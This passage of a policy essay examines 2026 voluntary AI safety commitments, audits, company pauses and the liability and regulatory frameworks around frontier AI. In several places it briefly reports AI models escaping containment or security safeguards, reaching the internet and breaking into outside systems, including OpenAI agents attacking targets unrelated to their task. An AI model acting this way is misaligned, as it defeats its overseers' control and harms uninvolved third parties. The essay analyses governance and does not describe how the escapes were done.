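| Internal team | December 31 | How much authority the team has |
| Outside auditor | Hired by December 31 | When the audit must end |
| Board committee | Aims to meet by January 31 | What it must do about a bad report |

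A company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have minimum standards in place, so the auditor may at first have little to measure the company against.

### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the accord "morally binding," but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no one announced a means of enforcing it. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and thought outsiders would find it very hard to examine such complex models. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with people who misuse AI. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead consumers.

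Compliance is therefore mainly up to people the company employs, hires or puts on its board. The government's part belongs to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the national cyber director will run a working group on the accord. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, but its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports or inadequate repairs.

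The events of June give some reason to take that warning seriously. Breaking the accord is not illegal, but a company that does so may annoy officials who can delay its next release. One of them is Emil Michael, who negotiated against Anthropic for the Pentagon and is now building the system through which developers will report hacks and other failures. A company in Anthropic's position might hesitate to tell an official like him about its mistakes early.

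### What the accord changed

Supporters and critics agree that the accord leaves the companies in charge, but disagree about whether that is enough. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes it as formalized self-regulation. Amodei called it only "a start," and Zuckerberg used the same words. Trump's adviser David Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute considered the accord a positive step in many ways but found other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, thinks that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks.

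The companies' conduct changed little at the time of signing. SiliconANGLE's *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026) points out that they already followed several of the practices. OpenAI, for instance, had an internal mechanism to keep the model behind the Hugging Face breach off the internet, but the model got past it. The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier. An internal team would not have helped much if those executives could overrule it, so the board committee may be the more valuable addition.

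Outside auditors are the most promising part of the accord, but it doesn't define who qualifies as one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments that differ vastly in rigor. One auditor might examine every major risk, while another accepts a narrow scope or reviews controls that it helped to design. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that careful auditors need protection from being undercut by careless ones. Both commentaries come from firms that sell audits and could profit from stricter rules about who may perform them. Their argument is still sound, because developers pay their auditors. An auditor that asks fewer questions can therefore win the contract, just as the most compliant supplier wins a contract with the Pentagon.

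Even a competent outsider can make mistakes. Nolan reports that Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a test because the outside firm running the test had misconfigured it. The model then broke into another company's systems.

A more basic limit is that the auditor assesses only whether controls are "operating as intended." If a company designs a filter to block 40 percent of dangerous biology questions and it does, the filter passes. The accord makes it more likely that a company knows how its safeguards perform, but it doesn't set a minimum level of performance.

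A second agreement followed in Britain in December. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies that accepted ten "Dumfries House Principles" after King Charles invited developers to a meeting in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit, drafted the principles to encourage a "human-centred approach" to AI. They are too new and general to have changed much yet, and the king cannot punish a company that ignores them.

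### A baseline that depends on officials

Within eight months in 2026, the same administration tried to exclude Anthropic from government work for keeping limits on its model, forced it to withdraw two models, and trusted it to police itself. Officials had different reasons each time, and The National (2026) remarked on how readily a White House committed to deregulation had intervened against this one company. None of these decisions needed a vote in Congress, and a new official could reverse any of them as quickly as it was made.

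Discretion lets officials respond to a dangerous model within days, whereas a published threshold such as 10^26 operations goes out of date as developers learn to get more from the same computing power. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, told reporters that the proposals in an earlier House report on AI had been "rendered obsolete" by technical progress. But a baseline that can change so quickly is a poor basis for a long-term safety promise, because a company can't know what it will have promised a year later.

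In a hypothetical example, a developer has promised to follow industry practice, measured against five competitors. The competitors' filters block 95, 90, 90, 85 and 40 percent of dangerous biology questions, and two of the five have an outside auditor. The five then sign an agreement like the White House accord, and the other three hire auditors. A year later, new officials complain that the filters obstruct medical research. The three companies in the middle loosen their filters to block 60 percent, and all five keep their auditors.

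| What the promise means | Before the agreement | After the agreement | After the officials' complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best practice | Auditor, 95% | Auditor, 95% | Auditor, 95% |
| Match typical practice | No auditor, 90% | Auditor, 90% | Auditor, 60% |
| Match the lowest practice | No auditor, 40% | Auditor, 40% | Auditor, 40% |

The agreement requires the developer to have an auditor even though it never signed, unless it had promised to match the best practice and therefore already needed one. Joint commitments are useful mainly because they can raise the lowest practice as well as the typical one. But the filter doesn't improve in any row. If the promise refers to typical practice, the officials' complaint then cuts the required filter by a third, and every auditor can still report that the controls operate as intended.

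The real clauses are more complicated, and good audits could have opposite effects under them. Thorough audits that competitors could read might give Anthropic the strong evidence its matching clause requires, and so oblige it to match its competitors. An audit that found flaws in a competitor's safeguards could help OpenAI confirm that they are weaker, which it must do before it lowers its own. For now, the accord sends the auditors' findings to each company's board committee and doesn't require anyone to publish them, so it may not provide much evidence for either clause.

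## How voluntary commitments have fared

The White House accord is only two months old, but AI companies made their first joint promises in July 2023, and most of their safety frameworks are more than a year old. Researchers have since compared what companies do with what they promised. In the second half of 2026, two leading developers held back some of their training. Many people had thought no company would do this while its rivals continued.

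### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The fourth edition came out in July. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, using public documents and a survey that five of them answered. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous capabilities to the treatment of whistleblowers.

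Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, and each decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B- | B+ | D+ |
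| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | D- | D | F |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | D- | F |

The three leading companies did much better at sharing information than at "existential safety," which covers plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

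The changes since the winter edition are harder to interpret. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. xAI fell from D to F, but this was also the first time it didn't return the survey, so the experts had less information about it. The institute kept the 35 earlier indicators and added one expert to the panel and two indicators, on serious incidents and on military use. The new indicators could lower a company's grade even if its conduct hadn't changed.

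The most important finding here is the institute's report that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. One expert thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." The complaint about OpenAI concerns its marginal-risk clause of April 2025, so part of this retreat predates the winter edition.

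The Axios article *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. One of those experts is Krueger, the critic of marginal risk. Mistral objected that the method penalizes developers of open-weight models, whose customers can add their own safety controls. These are good reasons to treat the grades as informed opinion. The finding about pauses is firmer, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework.

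Anthropic still got the highest grade for its framework. The experts liked its detailed definitions, its threat modeling and its use of outside reviewers. A company can therefore withdraw its most demanding promise and still rank first if it explains itself better than its competitors do.

### Promises to publish and to test

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (August 2025) rated 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed, using a detailed scoring guide based on the eight commitments from 2023. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 percent.

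The companies scored lowest on their promise to protect model weights. The average was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent. A zero means that a company has published nothing an outsider could give it credit for, though it may still be protecting its weights. Some secrecy about security is reasonable. The Future of Life Institute had the same difficulty and didn't try to grade companies' spending on the security of their weights. After more than three years, the public still can't tell whether most companies have kept this promise.

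The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check. Five of the nine companies in the index had done so by June 2026. Mistral and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, had signed in Seoul but had no framework two years later. All five published frameworks had also been updated, but the institute points out that legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching. Legislators therefore deserve some of the credit for the updates.

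Many frameworks are too vague for anyone to show that a company has broken them. The experts found that thresholds are rarely expressed in numbers. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. xAI has thresholds but no procedure for deciding about a release when one is crossed. This vagueness may be one reason there are so few undisputed cases of a broken promise.

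The scope of a promise can be just as uncertain. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the safety report that usually accompanies its models, and said that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. The 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful overall than the industry frontier, so whether the release broke them depends on whether that means the frontier of July 2023 or the one at the time of release. OpenAI decided for itself that the model didn't need a report, and people who had expected one could do little except complain.

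Companies have continued to test their models, but the testing has gaps. The experts credited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with documenting their tests for dangerous capabilities well, using outside testers and rewarding people who find flaws. But no company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model in the index would help people cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its tests.

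Timing is another weakness. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. Tests that end before public release can satisfy a promise of pre-release testing, but they come too late to prevent harm from earlier internal use. The break-in at Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased OpenAI model, happened the month after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

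### Promises about particular safeguards

The strongest example of a kept commitment is Anthropic's activation of its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. No law required them, and the company wasn't sure they were needed. Anthropic also kept the safeguards' filters when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026.

Even so, Anthropic didn't keep all of its original promise, because in the same month it dropped sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covered. The change may well have been justified, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, when the company had nothing to gain from it.

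Moonshot, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, gave up some performance for safety in October 2026. The Next Web reported that the company had removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Removing the material from training is sensible for an open-weight developer, since it can't rely on filters once people have downloaded the model. However, the previous model had scored only 33 percent, so Moonshot still released a model that was much better at hacking than the last one. The decision also covered only one model, so competitors and customers can't count on Moonshot to do the same with the next.

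Restrictions on military use have fared worse. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses, and all reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Those bans would have kept them out of an entire market. Anthropic had already dropped its broad ban by the time of its dispute with the Pentagon, but it refused to give up its last two, much narrower exclusions, even though this did the company considerable harm.

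### Promises to stop

By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The institute noted that these statements all depended on other leading companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time on terms everyone could verify. No company offered to go first. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which AI company employees signed that month, explained that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally.

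OpenAI slowed down alone within weeks. On August 7 it announced that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it paused some of its work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Eleven days later, it described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for the models it was preparing to release. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while smaller ones continued.

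This is the closest any developer has come to slowing its training because of a threshold in its own framework. But OpenAI said it took the measures because of both the evidence about Astra and its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July. The break-in was good reason to secure its research systems even without a framework. Since the two events came so close together, it is hard to know how much the threshold contributed.

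On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. He wanted time to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones.

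Amodei presented these steps as voluntary, and the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't clearly require any of them. They show that a leading company can hold itself back while its competitors continue, but not that a promise would make it do so.

### What the delay buys and what it costs

Amodei called a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect a much smaller effect on AI progress. Their model predicts that the pause will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

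The effect is so small because Anthropic is delaying one training run and not its research. Its staff can spend the six weeks finding better methods to use in the run that starts in January. A company that also stopped its research would lose much more time.

The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up. Lifland expects it to delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that it would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. They explain that research carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Both forecasts come from the same underlying model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

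These forecasts estimate how long it will be until more dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic said it wanted to protect its weights and improve its model's behavior. Six weeks of work could do a lot for both even if AI progress hardly slows, but that depends on what the staff achieve by January, which the forecasts don't cover.

The delay also seems to have done Anthropic little harm with investors. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. Investors who expected the company to fall behind its competitors would have sold. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to something else in the announcement. But if the delay did little harm, we can't infer much from it about whether Anthropic would keep a promise that seriously hurt its business.

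### Whether rivals followed

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own essay on the same day. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that they proposed shared safety standards and changing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz doesn't mention a new delay at OpenAI to match Anthropic's, and no other frontier developer is known to have announced one by December 5, though five days is a short time to expect one. OpenAI had also paused before Anthropic, in August. Lotz reports that it delayed training its most powerful models again in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

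Companies have been quicker to agree in public than to change their plans. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that when Amodei first called on the industry to slow down, in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him by that evening. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea two days earlier.

Less demanding practices may spread more easily. In September, Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee. It has since begun doing so, and Amodei notes that the White House accord called for similar steps across the industry.

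Amodei also describes how he thinks hiring creates this kind of influence. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is not neutral and gives no figures, but his account is plausible for practices that a competitor can adopt without losing months of work. It is less so for a long pause, which a competitor may prefer to exploit.

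### Competition and other causes

Promises to publish have lasted best, followed by promises to test and to maintain particular safeguards, and then promises to stop. Competition could explain this order, because stopping usually sets a developer back the most. But promises to stop are also the hardest to write well, and they depend on thresholds that nobody knows how to measure. Anthropic blamed both competition and these difficulties for its revision in February 2026.

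Few promises are tested, which makes the causes harder to separate. Suppose a company makes ten promises, and the situations they cover arise for only two. If it keeps one and breaks the other, it can claim to have kept nine of the ten, though it broke half of those that were tested. If it instead withdraws the second promise shortly before it would apply, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, it may never break one.

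Different causes should nevertheless leave different traces:

| Main cause of a revision | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Competition | The company loosens costly promises shortly before they apply, especially when rivals are close, and accepts the same rule if the law imposes it on everyone |
| Better understanding | The company tightens some rules and loosens others, soon after new evidence appears |
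| Unworkable rules | The company replaces an impossible rule with a strict one that it can meet, and would do so even without rivals |

Anthropic's many small revisions fit the second row fairly well, since it has tightened some rules and loosened others. The changes to the pledges to pause don't fit, because all four companies moved in the same direction. Anthropic turned its requirement for protection against state-level attackers into a recommendation for the industry. If the companies had all simply found their pledges unworkable, Anthropic could have set a lower requirement that it still had to meet before training. This suggests that competition played a part, although Karnofsky's argument that rigid targets distort a company's judgment is another possible explanation.

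OpenAI's marginal-risk clause is the simplest case because it explicitly allows OpenAI to lower safeguards in response to competitors' conduct. That doesn't mean competition caused every other change to OpenAI's framework.

The best evidence that competition weakens voluntary commitments may be the waiting period that Anthropic adopted in November. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones, but his own company will wait 14. He evidently considers the longer period workable and desirable, so neither better understanding nor an unworkable rule explains the difference. He may simply want to start small, as the word "experiment" suggests. But a company that waited 60 days alone would fall behind those that didn't wait, and a law would remove that disadvantage.

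Anthropic's conduct in January will provide more evidence. Amodei said the delay would last "at least" six weeks, so the company can extend it if its security and alignment work isn't finished. Each extra week would use up more of a lead that he measures in months, and a second delay would be stronger evidence than the first that Anthropic is willing to give up some of that lead.

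## Legal minimums and joint agreements

Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model for research, while asking for a law that would make every developer wait at least 60 days. Anthropic can choose only its own practice. A minimum that no single developer can lower requires someone else who can penalize companies that fall below it. Courts can impose penalties after an accident, regulators can impose them under a statute, and developers can try to penalize each other by agreement.

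### Industry custom in court

Under American negligence law, a company that harms someone by failing to take reasonable care has to pay damages. Its industry's common practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but a court may find that the whole industry was careless.

The best-known example is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. In 1928, the T.J. Hooper and another tug were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Weather forecasts went out by radio twice a day, and the tugs' masters would probably have taken shelter if they had heard them. But neither tug had a working receiver, and most tug owners didn't supply one. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs unseaworthy, because a receiver cost little, was reasonably reliable and gave the barges great protection. He wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged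 in the adoption of new and available devices."

Hand also reasoned more narrowly that the trade had no settled custom against receivers, since one line had fitted its tugs with them, and that the owners who did without were "too slack." The case is therefore better authority for requiring a precaution that a few companies have taken than for requiring one that nobody has tried. Hand did write, however, that some precautions are so vital that even universal neglect is no excuse.

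A developer that defends a weak biology filter by citing its competitors' filters is in much the same position as the tugs' owner. A victim's lawyers could cite Anthropic's classifiers as proof that better protection exists and that a company can afford it. An industry's best practice can therefore become evidence against companies that do less. The argument would be weaker if the leading company had dropped the safeguard too, or if courts judged AI developers as they have traditionally judged doctors, by the customary practice of the profession.

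In a later case, Hand suggested that reasonable care means taking a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm times the size of the loss. Suppose a filter costs a developer $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 1 in 1,000. It prevents an expected loss of $100 million a year, so leaving it out would be careless. But suppose competitors have no filters, and nine out of ten attackers stopped by this one would succeed with another model. The filter then prevents an expected loss of only $10 million a year, and the developer can argue that it wasn't worth having. Custom is no defense by itself, but a developer can still use Hand's formula to make the marginal-risk argument in court.

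### When several models contribute to one harm

A victim must also prove causation, usually by showing that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. A developer could reply that if it had used a filter, the attacker would just have gone to a competitor.

If two fires merge and burn down a house, and either would have been enough, American courts generally hold anyone who carelessly started one of them responsible. Otherwise each could escape liability by blaming the other. The same reasoning could apply to two developers whose models each gave an attacker complete instructions. The outcome is less clear if the second model was available but the attacker never used it. The victim would point out that courts don't usually excuse someone who did the damage because another person stood ready to do it. The developer would point out that courts don't usually hold a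 defendant liable for omitting a precaution that would have made no difference.

Sometimes nobody can tell who caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly in the same direction and a pellet hit a third man in the eye. California's Supreme Court made each hunter prove that the pellet wasn't his. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court let a woman whose mother had taken a harmful drug sue several manufacturers, each for damages in proportion to its market share. Several other states have rejected this market-share rule. A victim may need such rules most when the attacker used an open-weight model, which can run on the attacker's own computer and leave no records with the developer.

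How a court divides damages also affects how careful developers are. If five developers with equal market shares each pay a fifth, each compares the cost of a safeguard with a fifth of the harm. If the court can instead make any one of them pay the whole sum, each has to take the whole harm into account, even though it may later recover some from the others.

A developer might also argue that the attacker's crime, rather than its own carelessness, caused the harm. That defense tends to fail when the crime was foreseeable, and a company whose safety framework lists biological attacks as a threat would struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

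However, a company can't pay more in damages than it owns. A developer worth $500 billion that causes $5 trillion of harm would pay at most a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it far too little reason to be careful. No American court is known to have ruled on catastrophic misuse of a frontier model, and the first ruling would probably come years after the disaster. Some legislators want to make such cases easier to bring. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat published a draft in October 2026 to help people harmed by AI systems sue the developers.

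### State laws that enforce a company's own framework

California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. These companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it, publish a report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

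The law requires a framework to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices," but it doesn't set a level of protection or list any practices the company must adopt. A company may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. If OpenAI lowered a safeguard under its marginal-risk clause and met the clause's conditions, it would be following its framework and therefore, on this point, the law.

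The law does limit comparisons with competitors in one respect. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form, unless the source is another foundation model, the kind of general-purpose AI that chatbots run on. A developer therefore can't exclude a risk by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives the same instructions. However, the developer's main duty is to assess the risk and describe its response, rather than to reduce the risk to a fixed level.

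New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That was a substantive minimum, since a court could have found a risk unreasonable even if the company's framework allowed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act is stricter than California's in some ways. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million.

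Both laws give companies a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one. But they also make the remaining promises more believable. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with a framework, so competitors and customers can rely a little more on what a company publishes. Federal consumer law may have a similar effect. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on their recent security incidents, as part of an investigation into possible consumer protection violations.

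### What the European code requires

The European Union comes closer to a substantive minimum. Its AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm, and to protect the models from theft. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. A company may refuse to sign it, as Meta did, but must then show that it complies in another way.

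A company that signs the code may go ahead with a model only if it finds the model's systemic risks acceptable. It writes its own criteria for this, but it must send its framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, which can investigate. The code also sets some minimums that apply whatever criteria the company writes. For example, the company's security measures must address insiders as well as outside attackers not backed by a state.

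The code refers repeatedly to the state of the art, which it treats as more advanced than accepted best practice. This standard changes over time, but it doesn't depend on what most companies do. If every developer switched off a good filter, the filter would still be part of the state of the art, just as radio receivers were available in 1928 whether or not tug owners bought them.

Two provisions allow comparison with other models. The first exempts a model from the code's security commitment if it is less capable than a model that anyone can download, regardless of the downloadable model's safeguards. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so the commitment might stop covering a new closed model within half a year of its release. This exemption, like Google DeepMind's similar permission, is reasonable as far as theft is concerned.

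The second provision lets a company do less testing, and go without outside evaluators, if its model is at least about as safe as a reference model. The reference model's risks must be acceptable, and the company must know enough about that model's workings and safeguards. A careless competitor's model fails the first condition and most competitors' closed models fail the second, so a company will usually have to compare a new model with one of its own. The provision saves the company from repeating work but doesn't let it copy a competitor's weak safeguards.

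The fines also differ greatly in size. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, 3 percent is $1.5 billion, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, or 0.002 percent of revenue. In the two-developer game at L = 20, a fast developer would have to face a penalty of more than 1.2 points, almost a quarter of the 5 points each developer gets when both are careful, for being careful to be the better choice whatever its rival did. If regulators caught only half of the violations, the penalty would have to be twice as large. The game's numbers are invented, but a fine of $1 million clearly can't offset a valuable lead over competitors, so California's law has to rely mostly on publicity.

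### Whether Congress will override the states

Under the US Constitution, a federal statute can override state laws (pre-emption). As of early December 2026, Congress had not overridden the state laws on frontier AI. A year earlier, President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law.

Several drafts would have gone further. In June, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte proposed suspending state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the Great American AI Act would have left several recent state measures in place, including a transparency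 bill for the largest models that Illinois lawmakers passed in May.

A September draft from Senate negotiators offered more in exchange. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would override state AI laws but also give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. This could create a real legal minimum, because someone outside the company could refuse a release. But negligence law is mostly state law, so a broadly worded override could take away victims' right to sue before federal officials had set any standard to replace it.

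The elections of November 2026 make a quick override less likely. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and they will hold 30 governorships once the newly elected governors take office. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that states may move faster than Congress. In an exit poll they cite, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had heavily influenced their choice of candidates, but the new majority hasn't decided what kind of AI law it wants or which committee should write it.

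### Hassabis's standards body

Developers can set a common minimum without waiting for Congress. On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body for frontier AI modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by them and supervised by the government. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first share their models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release.

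The standards body that Hassabis has proposed would develop tests for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). If it found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown in development, Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports. Verification would therefore fall to an organization that the industry funds but no single developer controls.

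American law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to belong to FINRA, so a broker that FINRA expels loses most of its business. Hassabis's body would be voluntary at first, so a developer that left would lose only some of its reputation and could start selling its next model while the members were still waiting for their test results. The word "initially" in Axios's account suggests that sharing might become compulsory later, but this would probably require a law.

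Hassabis talked to the White House, European officials and rival developers, and hoped the body would be working before the end of the year. Peers, in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, names Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who praised the idea. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported a week after the announcement that support was still growing. But the government then created its own version, the White House framework of August 4, under which officials carry out a review, also of up to 30 days. The standards body is not known to have started work by early December.

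### Plans for pacing AI development

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes a three-step plan. First, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators much the same access as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The steps don't have to happen strictly in that order.

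Amodei wanted to slow down for two reasons. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and he feared this could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He was also alarmed by the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could be capable of taking over the entire internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research before models became that capable could greatly reduce the risk.

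The evaluators are the most practical part of the plan. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), they would have offices, badges and company laptops, and would check training as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. Their presence could make it harder for a company to secretly break an agreement to go slowly, which is a problem in the theoretical models. They could also give competitors the evidence they need before matching each other's restraint. Unlike bank supervisors, though, they would not have a regulator's legal powers behind them, and a developer that volunteered to admit them could ask them to leave.

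Amodei therefore wants governments to make the first step compulsory. In November, he set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. A company that broke such a law could face penalties, which his voluntary plan doesn't provide for.

OpenAI has called for international standards. Altman has also welcomed the idea of a federal framework with safety standards, and promised that OpenAI would copy Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. He added that the company didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety. OpenAI can adopt its own safeguards without either, but an international standard binds companies only if governments write it into their laws or keep noncompliant models out of their markets.

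### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that restrain trade. If two developers agree to delay their next models by three months, a court might treat this as an agreement to restrict output, which can be illegal whatever its purpose. Even when a court weighs the reasons for an agreement, it may not accept safety as a justification. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous construction.

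A relative commitment avoids part of this problem. A company that decides by itself to match what its competitors publicly do has not made an agreement with them, and parallel conduct alone isn't illegal. Anthropic can therefore follow its matching clause without an exemption. The companies would take a much greater legal risk if they first met to agree on how long each would wait.

The clearest attempt to solve this is the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that U.S. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would let companies share information about serious AI risks, such as help with weapons, loss of human control and theft by China. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of a model if they first told the Justice Department about the specific risk and the scope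 of the restriction.

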